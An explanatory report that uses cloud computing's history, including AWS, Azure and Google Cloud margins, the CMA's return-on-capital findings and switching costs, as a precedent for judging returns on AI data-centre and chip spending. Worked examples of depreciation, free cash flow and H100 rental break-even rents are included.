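# Cloud computing as a precedent for returns on AI infrastructure

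## What does a cloud provider rent out, and how is its profit measured?

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers, data storage and software over the internet. Customers pay for what they use instead of buying and housing their own servers, and the provider owns the machines and usually the buildings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have earned high profits this way. They and some newer rivals are now spending far more on data centres full of AI chips, processors that train and run AI models by doing many calculations in parallel. Amazon's management treats the early years of its own cloud business as a guide to how this spending will be recovered. Testing that comparison takes some accounting, because a cloud business can look very profitable on one measure and poor on another in the same year.

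### What customers rent

The basic product is the virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that the customer can use like a whole computer and start or stop within minutes. Amazon launched its version, EC2, in 2006. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon recalled that EC2 began with one type of machine in one location, ran only the Linux operating system, and had no virtual disks or private networks. The company added those later, along with hundreds of other services.

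Storage pricing is simpler, since customers pay for the amount of data they keep and for how long. Managed services are built on both rented machines and storage. A customer can run a database on a rented machine and maintain it, or pay more for one that the provider installs, updates and repairs. The bill then covers software and labour as well as hardware.

AI has added two products. One is the bare AI chip, which a customer rents by the hour or reserves for several years, often thousands at a time, and runs with its own software. The other is access to a finished AI model, which the provider runs on its own chips and charges for by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Amazon's version, Bedrock, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others, and Amazon (2026) reported that the number of tokens Bedrock handled had grown nearly seventeen-fold in a year.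 When a chip sits idle, the customer bears the cost if it has rented the chip for the month, but the provider bears it if it is selling tokens.

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres at the largest scale. Here the word means Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review of hyperscalers' capital spending, counts only four, leaving out Oracle, and criticises Morgan Stanley for counting eleven and Synergy Research for counting twenty-one. Unlike the others, Meta has mostly used its capacity itself, for Facebook, Instagram and its own AI. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

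The three big clouds are still much larger than the neoclouds. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) took in $46.0 billion. Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

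### Where a dollar of revenue goes

A hypothetical new company spent $200 million on servers, which it expects to use for six years, and $200 million on buildings and power equipment, which it expects to use for thirty. Customers pay it $100 million a year.

Of each dollar, 10 cents pays for electricity and 5 cents for land rent, repairs, insurance and property tax. Another 15 cents pays staff, with 5 going to the technicians who keep the data centre running and 10 to engineers, salespeople and managers. That leaves 70 cents.

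Depreciation accounts for 40 of the remaining 70 cents. It involves no cash payment now, because the company paid for its servers and buildings before the first customer arrived. Its accountants spread that price over the years of expected use, charging a sixth of the servers' cost ($33.3 million) and a thirtieth of the buildings' cost ($6.7 million) each year, for a total of $40 million. Subtracting depreciation leaves 30 cents of operating income. The company also borrowed $125 million at 8%, so interest is 10 cents. Tax at 20% on the remaining 20 cents is 4 cents, which leaves net income of 16 cents.

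Accountants add the 40 cents of depreciation back to profit to calculate how much cash came in, because the company didn't pay that money to anyone this year. Cash from operations is therefore 56 cents on the dollar. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure (capex), the money the company spends this year on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. If the company buys no such assets, free cash flow is $56 million. If it orders another $200 million of capacity, free cash flow is minus $144 million, but its profit for the year is the same.

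In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*).

Platformonomics describes capital expenditure as a cost that reduces cash first and earnings later, through depreciation. Companies charge the cost of a server against profit within a few years, but spread the cost of a building over decades. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's earnings call, that about three quarters of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

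### Two margins

Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, as a share of revenue. Companies differ on which costs they count as direct. If the made-up company counts power, space and its technicians, direct costs are 20 cents and gross margin is 80%. If it also counts depreciation, direct costs are 60 cents and gross margin is 40%. The business is the same in both cases, so comparing two providers' gross margins means little without knowing whether each counts depreciation as a direct cost.

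Operating margin avoids the problem. It is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including depreciation but not interest or tax. For the made-up company it is 30%. AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales, a margin of nearly 39%. Google Cloud's margin was 36.2%, up from the quarter before (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Both margins cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

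Azure's profit is harder to measure because Microsoft reports Azure in the same segment as its office software. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports operating income of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion, a margin of just under 50%, but those figures cover the whole company. Company-wide margins can also change for reasons unrelated to computing. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20% in a year, mostly because of a $9.9 billion legal settlement with US state attorneys general. Without the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%.

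### Return on capital

Operating margin compares profit with sales. It leaves out how much money owners and lenders invested to get those sales, which matters more than the margin for a business that buys servers and buildings.

Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit after tax, divided by the capital tied up in the business. The made-up company's operating profit is $30 million, or $24 million after tax, and its capital is $400 million, so its return is 6%. Another company with the same sales and the same 30% margin but only $120 million of capital would have a return of 20%.

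Whether 6% is a good return depends on the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require. Suppose the lenders require 8% and the shareholders, who get paid last, require 12%. The average, weighted by how much each group put in and adjusted for the tax that interest saves, is about 10%. The company would have to earn about $40 million a year on its $400 million to meet those requirements, but it earns $24 million. Its investors would have done better elsewhere, even though its operating margin is high by the standards of most industries.

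Depreciation can make a weak business look sound, because it reduces the recorded value of the equipment every year. Once the made-up company's assets are half worn out, the books show $200 million of capital, and the same $24 million of profit becomes a return of 12% instead of 6%. The true return, calculated from the cash flows over thirty years with servers replaced every six years at the same price, is about 9% a year, still short of 10%. That calculation also assumes that prices never fall. If they fell by 10%, the operating margin would drop to 22%, which still sounds healthy, but the thirty-year return would drop to roughly 6%.

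When Amazon announced about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, it defended the spending by saying that it expected a strong long-term return on invested capital, but it did not give a figure for that return.

### What growth does to cash

Now suppose the made-up company grows by half each year. Every extra dollar of yearly revenue requires $4 of new capacity, which the company pays for in one year and opens at the start of the next. Shareholders supply the extra money, so interest stays at $10 million. After three years of this, the company stops ordering new capacity.

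| Year | Revenue ($m) | Operating margin | Cash from operations ($m) | Capital expenditure ($m) | Free cash flow ($m) | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30% | 56 | 200 | −144 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 30% | 88 | 300 | −212 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 225 | 30% | 136 | 450 | −314 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 338 | 30% | 208 | 0 | 208 | 7.0% |

Operating income more than triples while the margin stays constant. Free cash flow falls each year, then jumps to positive $208 million as soon as the equipment orders stop. The return on capital rises slowly, but only because the older equipment is losing book value.

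Before interest, free cash flow equals capital multiplied by the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate of capital. In year 1 the company's capital grows 40%, from $400 million to $560 million, so free cash flow before interest is $400 million times (6% − 40%), or minus $136 million. Interest, after the tax it saves, brings it to minus $144 million. Even an excellent business earning 25% on its capital would have negative free cash flow if it expanded at 40% a year. So negative free cash flow in a fast-growing cloud company is weak evidence that the investment is bad, and free cash flow turning positive when growth slows is equally weak evidence that it was good.

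Amazon's 2025 results show the same pattern on a far larger scale. Revenue rose 12% to $717 billion, but free cash flow fell from $38 billion to $11 billion because, as GeekWire reported, capital expenditure rose by $50.7 billion.

### How much the large companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for all of 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts at nearly three times the 2024 level.

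| Company | 2025 ($bn) | Third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Guidance for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 78.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Together | 416 | 210 | 720–740 |

Not all of this spending is on cloud capacity, or even AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), robots and satellites; AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet's spending serves Search and YouTube as well as Google Cloud. Totals also differ between sources, partly because some leave out finance leases, under which a company takes servers now and pays for them over their useful life. Platformonomics includes them, which probably explains why its 2025 figure for Amazon is higher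 than D'Innocenzio's $128 billion. Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 is cash spending only, so it excludes any such leases.

Spending guidance has mostly risen, except at Microsoft, which lowered its 2026 figure from $175 billion to $170 billion and whose finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the quarter's lower-than-forecast spending to late deliveries of capacity from other companies (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon has promised "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet a significant increase, which Gerut expects to bring Alphabet's total for the year to $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

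According to Platformonomics, AWS's capital expenditure fell gradually as a share of its revenue from 2015 to 2023, then rose above 75% in 2025. Oracle spent 3.7 times as much on infrastructure per dollar of revenue as AWS did. If revenue does not rise in turn, spending on this scale lowers the return on capital, even if the profit margin looks good.

### The argument from precedent

Amazon defends the spending largely by pointing to its own past. It told shareholders in a letter that as AWS took off, capital expenditure rose and free cash flow suffered. In an October 2026 interview, covered by 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon has to invest in a data centre building about two years ahead, though the building lasts thirty years, and buys the servers only a few months before it needs them. Fast growth therefore hurts free cash flow early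 on, and the returns arrive once everything is running. Jassy added that if the demand failed to appear, Amazon would not buy the servers.

The account of the timing is right, and the option to hold back servers has some value, though less when servers and chips make up most of the cost. But the hypothetical company went through the same early years and the same recovery without ever earning its cost of capital. AWS and a mediocre imitator could have had similar cash flows at the start. AWS differed in the return it later earned, and early cash flows cannot show whether AI capacity will earn a similar return.

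SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union pension funds, has put forward a shareholder resolution asking Amazon's board to report the company's return on AI data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI labs. The report would include the future revenue needed to match Amazon's returns over the past ten years. The made-up company would need revenue of about $104 million a year instead of $100 million to earn 10% over thirty years, provided its costs stayed the same and its prices held. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Amazon, because its published results do not separate the capital or profit of its AI business from the rest of AWS.

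Cloud computing is a precedent for returns on AI infrastructure only if the causes of its profit are present again. The large cloud providers charged customers well above what the machines cost them for years, and customers stayed. One possible reason is that moving data and software elsewhere was slow and expensive. In that case, a buyer that can shift its work to another supplier's chips in a few weeks will not pay the same premium. Another possible reason is that no rival could match the providers' scale, in which case the number of companies now building AI infrastructure matters more.

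## How did the large clouds earn high margins on rented computers?

When Amazon began renting out virtual machines in 2006, many people in the industry expected the business to become a commodity, like electricity supply. One company's virtual machine does much the same job as another's, so they expected buyers to choose on price and rivals to undercut each other until margins were thin. Amazon's own executives used to describe AWS as a high-volume, low-margin business.

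Prices fell, but so did costs. AWS (2025) told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, that it had cut prices at least 151 times since its launch, or about eight times a year. A provider's margin can still rise if its costs fall faster than its prices. Suppose it charges $1.00 for a unit of computing that costs it 80 cents, and some years later charges 70 cents for a unit that costs 42 cents. Customers pay 30% less, but the provider's margin has doubled from 20% to 40%. For this reason, the CMA's *Appendix F*, the pricing annex to its 2025 report on the cloud market, gives falling prices little weight.

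### AWS's profits and Google's losses

Until 2015 outsiders could only guess whether AWS made money, because Amazon reported it together with other small businesses. That April the company published separate results for the first time. AWS had earned $265 million of operating income on $1.57 billion of sales in the first quarter, a margin of 17%. The margin kept rising, and from 2017 it never fell below 25% for a full year. These yearly operating margins come from the CMA's *Appendix E*, the annex on profitability:

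| Year | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25% | – |
| 2018 | 28% | −74% |
| 2019 | 26% | −52% |
| 2020 | 30% | −43% |
| 2021 | 30% | −16% |
| 2022 | 29% | −11% |
| 2023 | 27% | 5% |
| 2024 | 37% | 14% |

Margins in single quarters swung more widely. According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a compilation from Amazon's filings, AWS's margin was 35.4% in the first quarter of 2022, 24.0% a year later and 38.1% in the third quarter of 2024. Customers trimmed their cloud bills in 2022 and 2023, while depreciation continued on servers AWS had already bought. Growth then recovered and Amazon cut staff. It also depreciated its servers over a longer period, which raised the margin by as much as three percentage points. In the first three quarters of 2025 the margin was 39.5%, 32.9% and 34.6%.

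Google Cloud sold services similar to those of AWS and lost about $12 billion between 2020 and 2022, though its results also include Google's office software. It made its first annual profit in 2023, partly because Google had begun spreading the cost of its servers over six years instead of four. Renting out computers was therefore not profitable in itself, even for a company as technically capable as Google, and AWS had advantages that took time and size to build.

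### Why renting can be cheaper than owning

A company that runs its own servers has to buy enough for its busiest hours, and some of them stand idle the rest of the time. A provider that serves many companies needs fewer machines than they would need separately, because the companies are busy at different times.

Suppose 100 companies each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and each wants enough servers to cover demand two standard deviations above its average. If they buy their own, each needs 160 servers, and together they need 16,000. If they all rent from one provider and their busy times are unrelated, highs at some companies offset lows at others. The standard deviation of total demand then grows only with the square root of the number of customers, so it is 30 × √100 = 300 servers. The provider can cover two standard deviations above average total demand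 with 10,000 + 2 × 300 = 10,600 servers, about a third fewer.

If a server costs $100 a month to own and run, each company was paying $16,000 a month for its own servers. The provider's cost per customer is $10,600, so it can charge $14,000, which saves the customer an eighth, and still keep a margin of 24%.

The saving shrinks when customers are busy at the same time, as online shops are in late November. If the demands of any two customers have a correlation of 0.25, the provider in the example needs about 13,000 servers. The saving also levels off fairly early as a provider adds customers. When customers' demands are unrelated, spare capacity is 6% of average demand at 100 customers and 0.6% at 10,000, so a medium-sized provider pools demand almost as well as AWS does. Pooling therefore explains why companies moved to the cloud, but not why the providers kept so much of the saving. Competition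 among enough equally efficient providers would have pushed the $14,000 down towards $10,600.

Providers can also sell the same processor more than once. Most virtual machines sit nearly idle for much of the time customers pay for them, and the software that divides up a physical server can give the unused processor time to another customer. AWS does this openly with its cheap "burstable" machines. A typical one guarantees continuous use of only 20% of each virtual processor and lets the customer save up unused time for short bursts. One full-time processor can carry five such customers, and if each pays half the full-time price, AWS collects two and a half times the full-time price. The real gain is smaller, because an idle program still occupies its memory. AWS reserves the processor for one customer on most of its other machine types.

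### Scale and in-house chips

The largest providers have lower average costs than small ones, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). They order huge numbers of servers, built to their own designs, directly from manufacturers. They also spread the cost of writing software across more customers. A provider that spends $2 billion a year on software engineers spends half its revenue on them if it sells $4 billion of services, but only 5% if it sells $40 billion. Google Cloud's revenue grew from under $6 billion in 2018 to about $43 billion in 2024, and its margin improved every year.

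Smaller providers earned lower margins. The CMA estimated that the public cloud business of OVHcloud, a French company, had gross margins of 25% to 52% from 2020 to 2024, counting depreciation as a direct cost. Microsoft's cloud products earned 67% to 72% over the same years. Some of that gap exists because Microsoft's cloud figures include office software and part of LinkedIn, so the gap overstates the advantage of scale.

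Scale also made it worthwhile for AWS to design its own processors. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, in 2015 and introduced Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, in 2018. Suppose a cloud company buys processors for $5,000 each that cost $2,000 to manufacture. The chip company gets the $3,000 difference and has to pay its designers out of it. If the cloud company instead spends $300 million on its own design and uses a million of the chips, the design costs $300 a chip and the company saves $2,700 on each. If it needed only 50,000 chips, the design would cost $6,000 a chip and it would be better off buying. AWS passes on some of the saving to customers. Its list prices for Graviton machines have been about 20% below those of comparable machines with Intel processors.

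### Software sold on top

Managed databases bring in much more revenue than the machines they run on. With RDS, its managed database service, AWS installs and updates the database, makes backups, and switches to a standby when something fails.

In AWS's main US region, the list price of a common machine with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory has long been 9.6 cents an hour. A machine of the same size running MySQL, a free open-source database, under AWS's managed database service, RDS, has been 17.1 cents. AWS gets 78% more revenue for very little extra hardware. It has to pay the engineers who build and run the RDS automation, but the same automation serves every customer.

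Microsoft's accounts give some idea of how much software adds to margins. The CMA put Azure's operating margin between 20% and 40% in each of the four years to 2024. Azure's division, which also sells Windows Server, the SQL Server database and the code-sharing service GitHub, earned between 40% and 60%.

Much of this software runs on only one cloud. Microsoft complained to the CMA that Amazon does not license its own databases, such as Aurora and DynamoDB, to competitors at any price. Microsoft licenses its software to other clouds, but the CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay more for it than Microsoft's own cloud customers do. In both cases, customers who depend on the software have a reason to stay with the company that makes it.

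### Storage

Storage works differently from the rest of the business. Its unit price is low, but the bill tends to grow without further selling because companies rarely delete much data. In 2025 AWS's standard storage service, S3, charged from 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month in its main US region, and bringing data in was free. Amazon does not publish what it earns on storage, and it may benefit more from the computing that customers buy to use their data.

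AWS charges nothing to move stored data to its own computers in the same region. Customers paid an egress fee to send data out over the internet, starting at 9 cents per gigabyte and falling with volume. A customer with 100 terabytes would pay about $2,300 a month to store it and about $7,800 to take it all out once. Leaving would therefore incur a one-off charge equal to three or four months of storage, which most businesses could afford.

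The fee matters more to a customer that leaves its data at AWS and wants to rent computers elsewhere. If the customer processes all 100 terabytes every month and spends $20,000 a month on AWS computers to do it, a rival would have to be 39% cheaper just to offset the monthly egress fee. Holding the data therefore lets AWS charge more for computing.

### Why customers stay

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. It blamed egress fees and technical differences between the providers' services, which force customers to rework their software and retrain their staff. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had earlier reported that the hyperscalers charged significantly higher egress fees than other providers.

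The difficulty of switching providers affects prices even for customers who never consider leaving, because a customer who could leave easily can ask for a discount and expect to get one. Ofcom argued in its *Cloud services market study final report* that market leaders gain a degree of market power when customers cannot credibly threaten to leave. Providers do compete hard for customers moving to the cloud for the first time.

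AWS rejects this account. It argues that businesses keep the same accounting software or email provider for years because changing is a nuisance and the service is good, and that the regulator never established how much switching a competitive market would have. It also says that its fees for sending data to the internet (egress fees) fell by almost 40% between 2018 and 2023, and that more than 90% of the customers who send data out pay nothing, thanks to a free monthly allowance. But customers deterred by the fees never pay them, so actual spending on egress fees can understate how far they discourage people from moving, as the CMA's *Appendix M* points out.

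AWS has a stronger case on the cost of leaving for good. It has waived egress fees for departing customers since March 2024, and its margin a year later was the highest in Hudson Labs' figures. If the fees had been keeping customers from leaving, some sign of that should have appeared by then. The larger obstacles are probably the work of rebuilding software and the fees customers pay when they use two clouds at once.

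Both obstacles are now shrinking. The European Union's Data Act caps switching charges at the costs providers incur, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft offered in Britain to charge no egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, and lower fees for customers who use several clouds. The regulator also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving, at least somewhat. If they do, the older cloud business will lose some of its protection just as the providers are looking to it to pay for AI.

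### Who paid during the early years

Microsoft says Azure first made a profit in its 2020 financial year, ten years after its launch. Google Cloud took even longer. Few independent companies could have kept raising money for a business that was unprofitable for so long, but Microsoft could use profits from Windows and Office, and Google could use profits from search advertising. Amazon's retail business helped pay for AWS's early growth.

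The CMA calculated that long-term debt made up 3% or less of the capital of Amazon and Microsoft, so neither company had to cut investment to meet interest payments. Funding from the parent companies still had a cost, but it gave the cloud businesses time to reach a profitable size. The amount of money required also discouraged other companies from trying to do the same. Microsoft estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have together made about $700 billion in capital expenditure since Azure's launch, though not all of it went on the cloud.

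### Did the profits exceed the cost of capital?

The CMA examined the providers' returns because high profits in a competitive market should attract rivals, who bring prices down. Returns that stay well above the cost of capital for years are a sign that something is keeping rivals out.

The CMA calculated each business's return on capital. It counted AWS's capital as total assets minus unpaid bills to suppliers and an estimate of what customers had paid in advance. It measured profit before tax, so it needed a cost of capital before tax as well. Since the companies had so little debt, it used the return that shareholders require:

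cost of equity = safe return + beta × (return on the stock market − safe return)

Beta measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the market. At the low end, the safe return was 0.2% after inflation, beta was 1.0 and the market premium was 6.0%, which gives a return of 6.2% after inflation. Adding 2% inflation raises this to about 8.3%, and allowing for 15% tax brings it to 9.8%. Higher assumptions gave 13.9%. The regulator settled on a range of 10% to 14%.

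AWS's return was above 20% in every year from 2018 to 2024. The exact figures are confidential, but the CMA published two alternative versions that use different definitions of capital.

| Financial year | AWS's return, after subtracting estimated short-term liabilities | AWS's return, nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37% | 28% |
| 2021 | 37% | 29% |
| 2022 | 32% | 26% |
| 2023 | 28% | 23% |
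| 2024 | 30% | 26% |

Azure's return has exceeded the cost of capital since Microsoft's 2021 financial year, and the wider division earned a pre-tax return of more than 45% in every year from 2018 to 2024. By the same measure, the made-up company with $400 million of capital and a 30% operating margin earned 7.5%. AWS also had a 30% margin in 2020, but its return was 37% because it needed roughly 80 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, while the made-up company needed $4. By 2024 AWS needed about $1.20, so its return was lower than in 2020 even though its margin had risen by seven points.

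The same figures imply that AWS could have charged 17% to 25% less in 2024 and still covered its cost of capital, if its sales volume and costs had stayed the same. The calculation is rough, but the gap is large enough to allow for sizable errors.

Both companies objected to the analysis. AWS argued that high profits are normal in an industry where firms take risks and compete by innovating, and that its own returns were in the middle of the range for cloud providers. It also wanted the CMA to count its brand, goodwill and other intangible assets as capital, which would have lowered its return. The CMA refused, partly because goodwill, the premium a buyer pays for a business above the value of its separate assets, can include the very profits under investigation. When the CMA added an estimate for the intangible assets of companies AWS had bought, AWS's return changed by less than a tenth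 of a percentage point.

One of Microsoft's better points was that longer accounting lives for servers had raised reported profits. The CMA replied that they also leave more capital on the books, so the two effects largely offset each other in the return. Another was that the CMA's beta was too low because Amazon and Microsoft make up so much of the stock market index. Using data for each company separately raised the top of the cost-of-capital range only to 14.6% for AWS, far below its returns.

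Microsoft's most useful objection was that the calculation left out the cost of building Azure, because equipment from the early years had worn out before 2018 and was no longer on the books. The CMA answered that any income from those years was missing too, and that it wanted to know how profitable the business was now. That is a fair answer for a competition regulator, but the losses of the first ten years matter to an investor deciding whether to build a new cloud, and the CMA's figures for Azure leave them out. AWS's record is stronger evidence because its return has been above the cost of capital since 2015, nine years after launch.

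Even so, almost all of this record comes from ordinary cloud services. The CMA thought Microsoft's returns in 2023 and 2024 would have been higher without AI.

### Causes of profit to look for in AI capacity

- Customers were busy at different times and gave capacity back when they didn't need it.
- They left much of what they rented idle, so the provider could sell some of it again.
- Only a few companies were large enough to reach the lowest costs.
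- AWS used enough processors to justify designing its own and keeping the chip company's profit.
- Customers paid extra for databases and other software, often available from only one provider.
- Their data was stored with the provider, and using it elsewhere was expensive.
- Rebuilding software for another cloud took more effort than most customers thought it was worth.
- A profitable parent covered years of losses with very little borrowing.
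- Each dollar of yearly sales needed only about a dollar of capital.

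## What does a rented AI chip earn over its life?

By 2024 AWS needed about $1.20 of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, and AI chips need more. A chip that costs $40,000 and rents for $2.35 an hour, a typical price in March 2026, brings in about $14,400 a year if customers pay for 70% of its hours. When the chip is new, that works out to about $2.80 of capital per dollar of yearly sales. AWS's figure includes older equipment, so a chip halfway through its accounting life is a closer match. It would need about $1.40, not counting the building. A chip's owner has only a few years to earn back the purchase price, and the chances of doing so depend mostly on future rents.

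### The reference chip

The reference chip is an invented example, and every figure derived from it is an illustration. It is in the same class as Nvidia's H100, the chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023, and its $40,000 price includes its share of the server and network. Customers pay for 6,132 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Electricity costs the owner 5 cents for each paid hour. Data centre space costs 36 cents an hour whether or not a customer is paying, or $3,154 a year.

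yearly cash = paid hours × (rent − power) − space

At $2.35 an hour, that is 6,132 × $2.30 − $3,154, or about $10,950 a year.

Payback time is the purchase price divided by yearly cash, here about 3.7 years. It is easy to calculate, but it leaves out whatever the chip earns afterwards.

Break-even rent is the rent at which the chip earns back exactly its purchase price over its life. To do that in six years, it has to earn $6,667 a year after costs. Adding $3,154 a year for space and dividing by the paid hours gives $1.60 an hour, and 5 cents for power brings the rent to $1.65. If the chip earns money for only four years, the break-even rent is $2.20.

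An owner who only breaks even has tied up $40,000 for years and gained nothing. If the owner requires a 10% annual return, a dollar received in one year is worth 91 cents today, and one received in six years is worth 56 cents. The chip then has to produce about $9,184 a year for six years, instead of the $6,667 needed to break even.

| Years of earning | Rent that returns the price | Rent that earns 10% a year |
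|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.65 | $2.06 |
| 4 | $2.20 | $2.62 |

The internal rate of return reverses this calculation, starting from the cash and finding the percentage. It is the interest rate a bank would have to pay on a $40,000 deposit for six yearly withdrawals of $10,950 to empty the account exactly, which is about 16%.

These estimates are based on a constant rent. If the rent starts at $2.35 and falls by 18% a year, it is 87 cents in the sixth year. Yearly cash drops from $10,950 to about $1,900, and the chip never pays for itself.

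| Rent over six years | Total cash | Payback | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $2.35 | $65,700 | 3.7 years | 16% |
| Falls 6% a year | $53,700 | 4.2 years | 10% |
| Falls 18% a year | $35,000 | never | −5% |

An owner who requires a 10% return can therefore accept rent falling by only about 6% a year. The table leaves out resale value and failed chips, and it excludes staff, software and sales costs. Every $1,000 a year of such costs would add 16 cents to the break-even rent.

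The assumed power cost is probably a little low. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, model a server with eight H100s that draws 7.3 kilowatts on average while training AI models. With 30% more for cooling and other losses, each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 9.5 cents an hour, which would raise each break-even rent by less than 5 cents. Rents have moved by far more than that in a single month.

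### What customers have paid

The price of renting an H100 depends on the contract. A customer can rent one by the hour on demand, or sign for a year or more at a lower, privately negotiated rate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about their contracts. The one-year prices below, from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, cover the middle half of the market. The composite index itself blends many kinds of price and gives extra weight to hyperscalers.

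| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
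| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

At the peak, customers paid $8 an hour or more. The peak was much more likely in mid-2023 than in late 2024. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) gives the later date, but SemiAnalysis's composite was already below $4 by then. One-year contracts never came close to $8. The middle of their range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026.

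The composite index hardly moved during that rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, providers set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally, when too many chips sit idle or none are left. By February 2026 none were left, so new customers could not rent at the posted price. An investor who followed only posted prices would have missed the recovery.

Transaction and advertised prices also differed later in the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised prices. The index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, from about $2.62. AWS was charging $5.97 per H100-hour for blocks of capacity that customers pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October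 2026).

As a rough historical test, suppose the reference chip's owner had bought it in spring 2023 and signed a new one-year contract each spring at the middle of SemiAnalysis's price range. With the same costs and 70% of hours paid for, the chip would have brought in about $15,200 in the first year, $11,000 in the second, $8,500 in the third and $11,300 in the fourth. It would have paid for itself after about three and a half years. The 70% is cautious, because a customer on a one-year contract normally pays for every hour.

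The A100, the generation before the H100, has a longer price record. AWS launched its A100 machines in November 2020 at $32.77 an hour for eight chips, or about $4.10 each. In October 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) listed A100s at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour from Massed Compute, a smaller provider that charged $2.73 for an H100. The drop from $4.10 to $1.35 averages about 17% a year, close to the 18% in the losing case above. Part of that drop comes from comparing a hyperscaler's list price with a cheaper provider's, so A100 rental prices probably fell more slowly.

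### Why rents fell and then rose

In 2023 few providers had H100s and many AI companies wanted them. High rents attracted new providers, more than 300 by Crosley's count. By late 2024 rents had fallen, and Cheah's *$2 H100s* described the fall as a burst bubble. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) called H100 rental a buyers' market in March 2025, and pointed out that newer chips keep making computing cheaper.

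Once an owner has bought a chip, its price no longer affects the decision to rent it out. The reference chip costs about 56 cents per paid hour to power and house, so renting it at $1.20 is better than leaving it idle, even though its owner will never recover the $40,000 at that rate. Providers with spare chips can therefore push rents well below break-even, and for a time they did. SemiAnalysis describes several neoclouds bidding for the same customers before late 2025, each trying to keep its chips rented before the next generation arrived.

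TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller providers pushed the average down. Customers of the four large companies had reasons besides price to stay, including data and software already in the same cloud. These companies' posted prices may overstate what they charge, though, since big customers negotiate discounts.

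H100 rents did not keep falling, because demand grew faster than the supply of new chips. Most people in the market had expected rents to fall further as Nvidia shipped Blackwell, the next generation, which does the same work at much lower cost. Demand grew as companies adopted freely available AI models that they could run on rented hardware, and as people used AI to generate images and video. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, also used far more computing than chatbots did.

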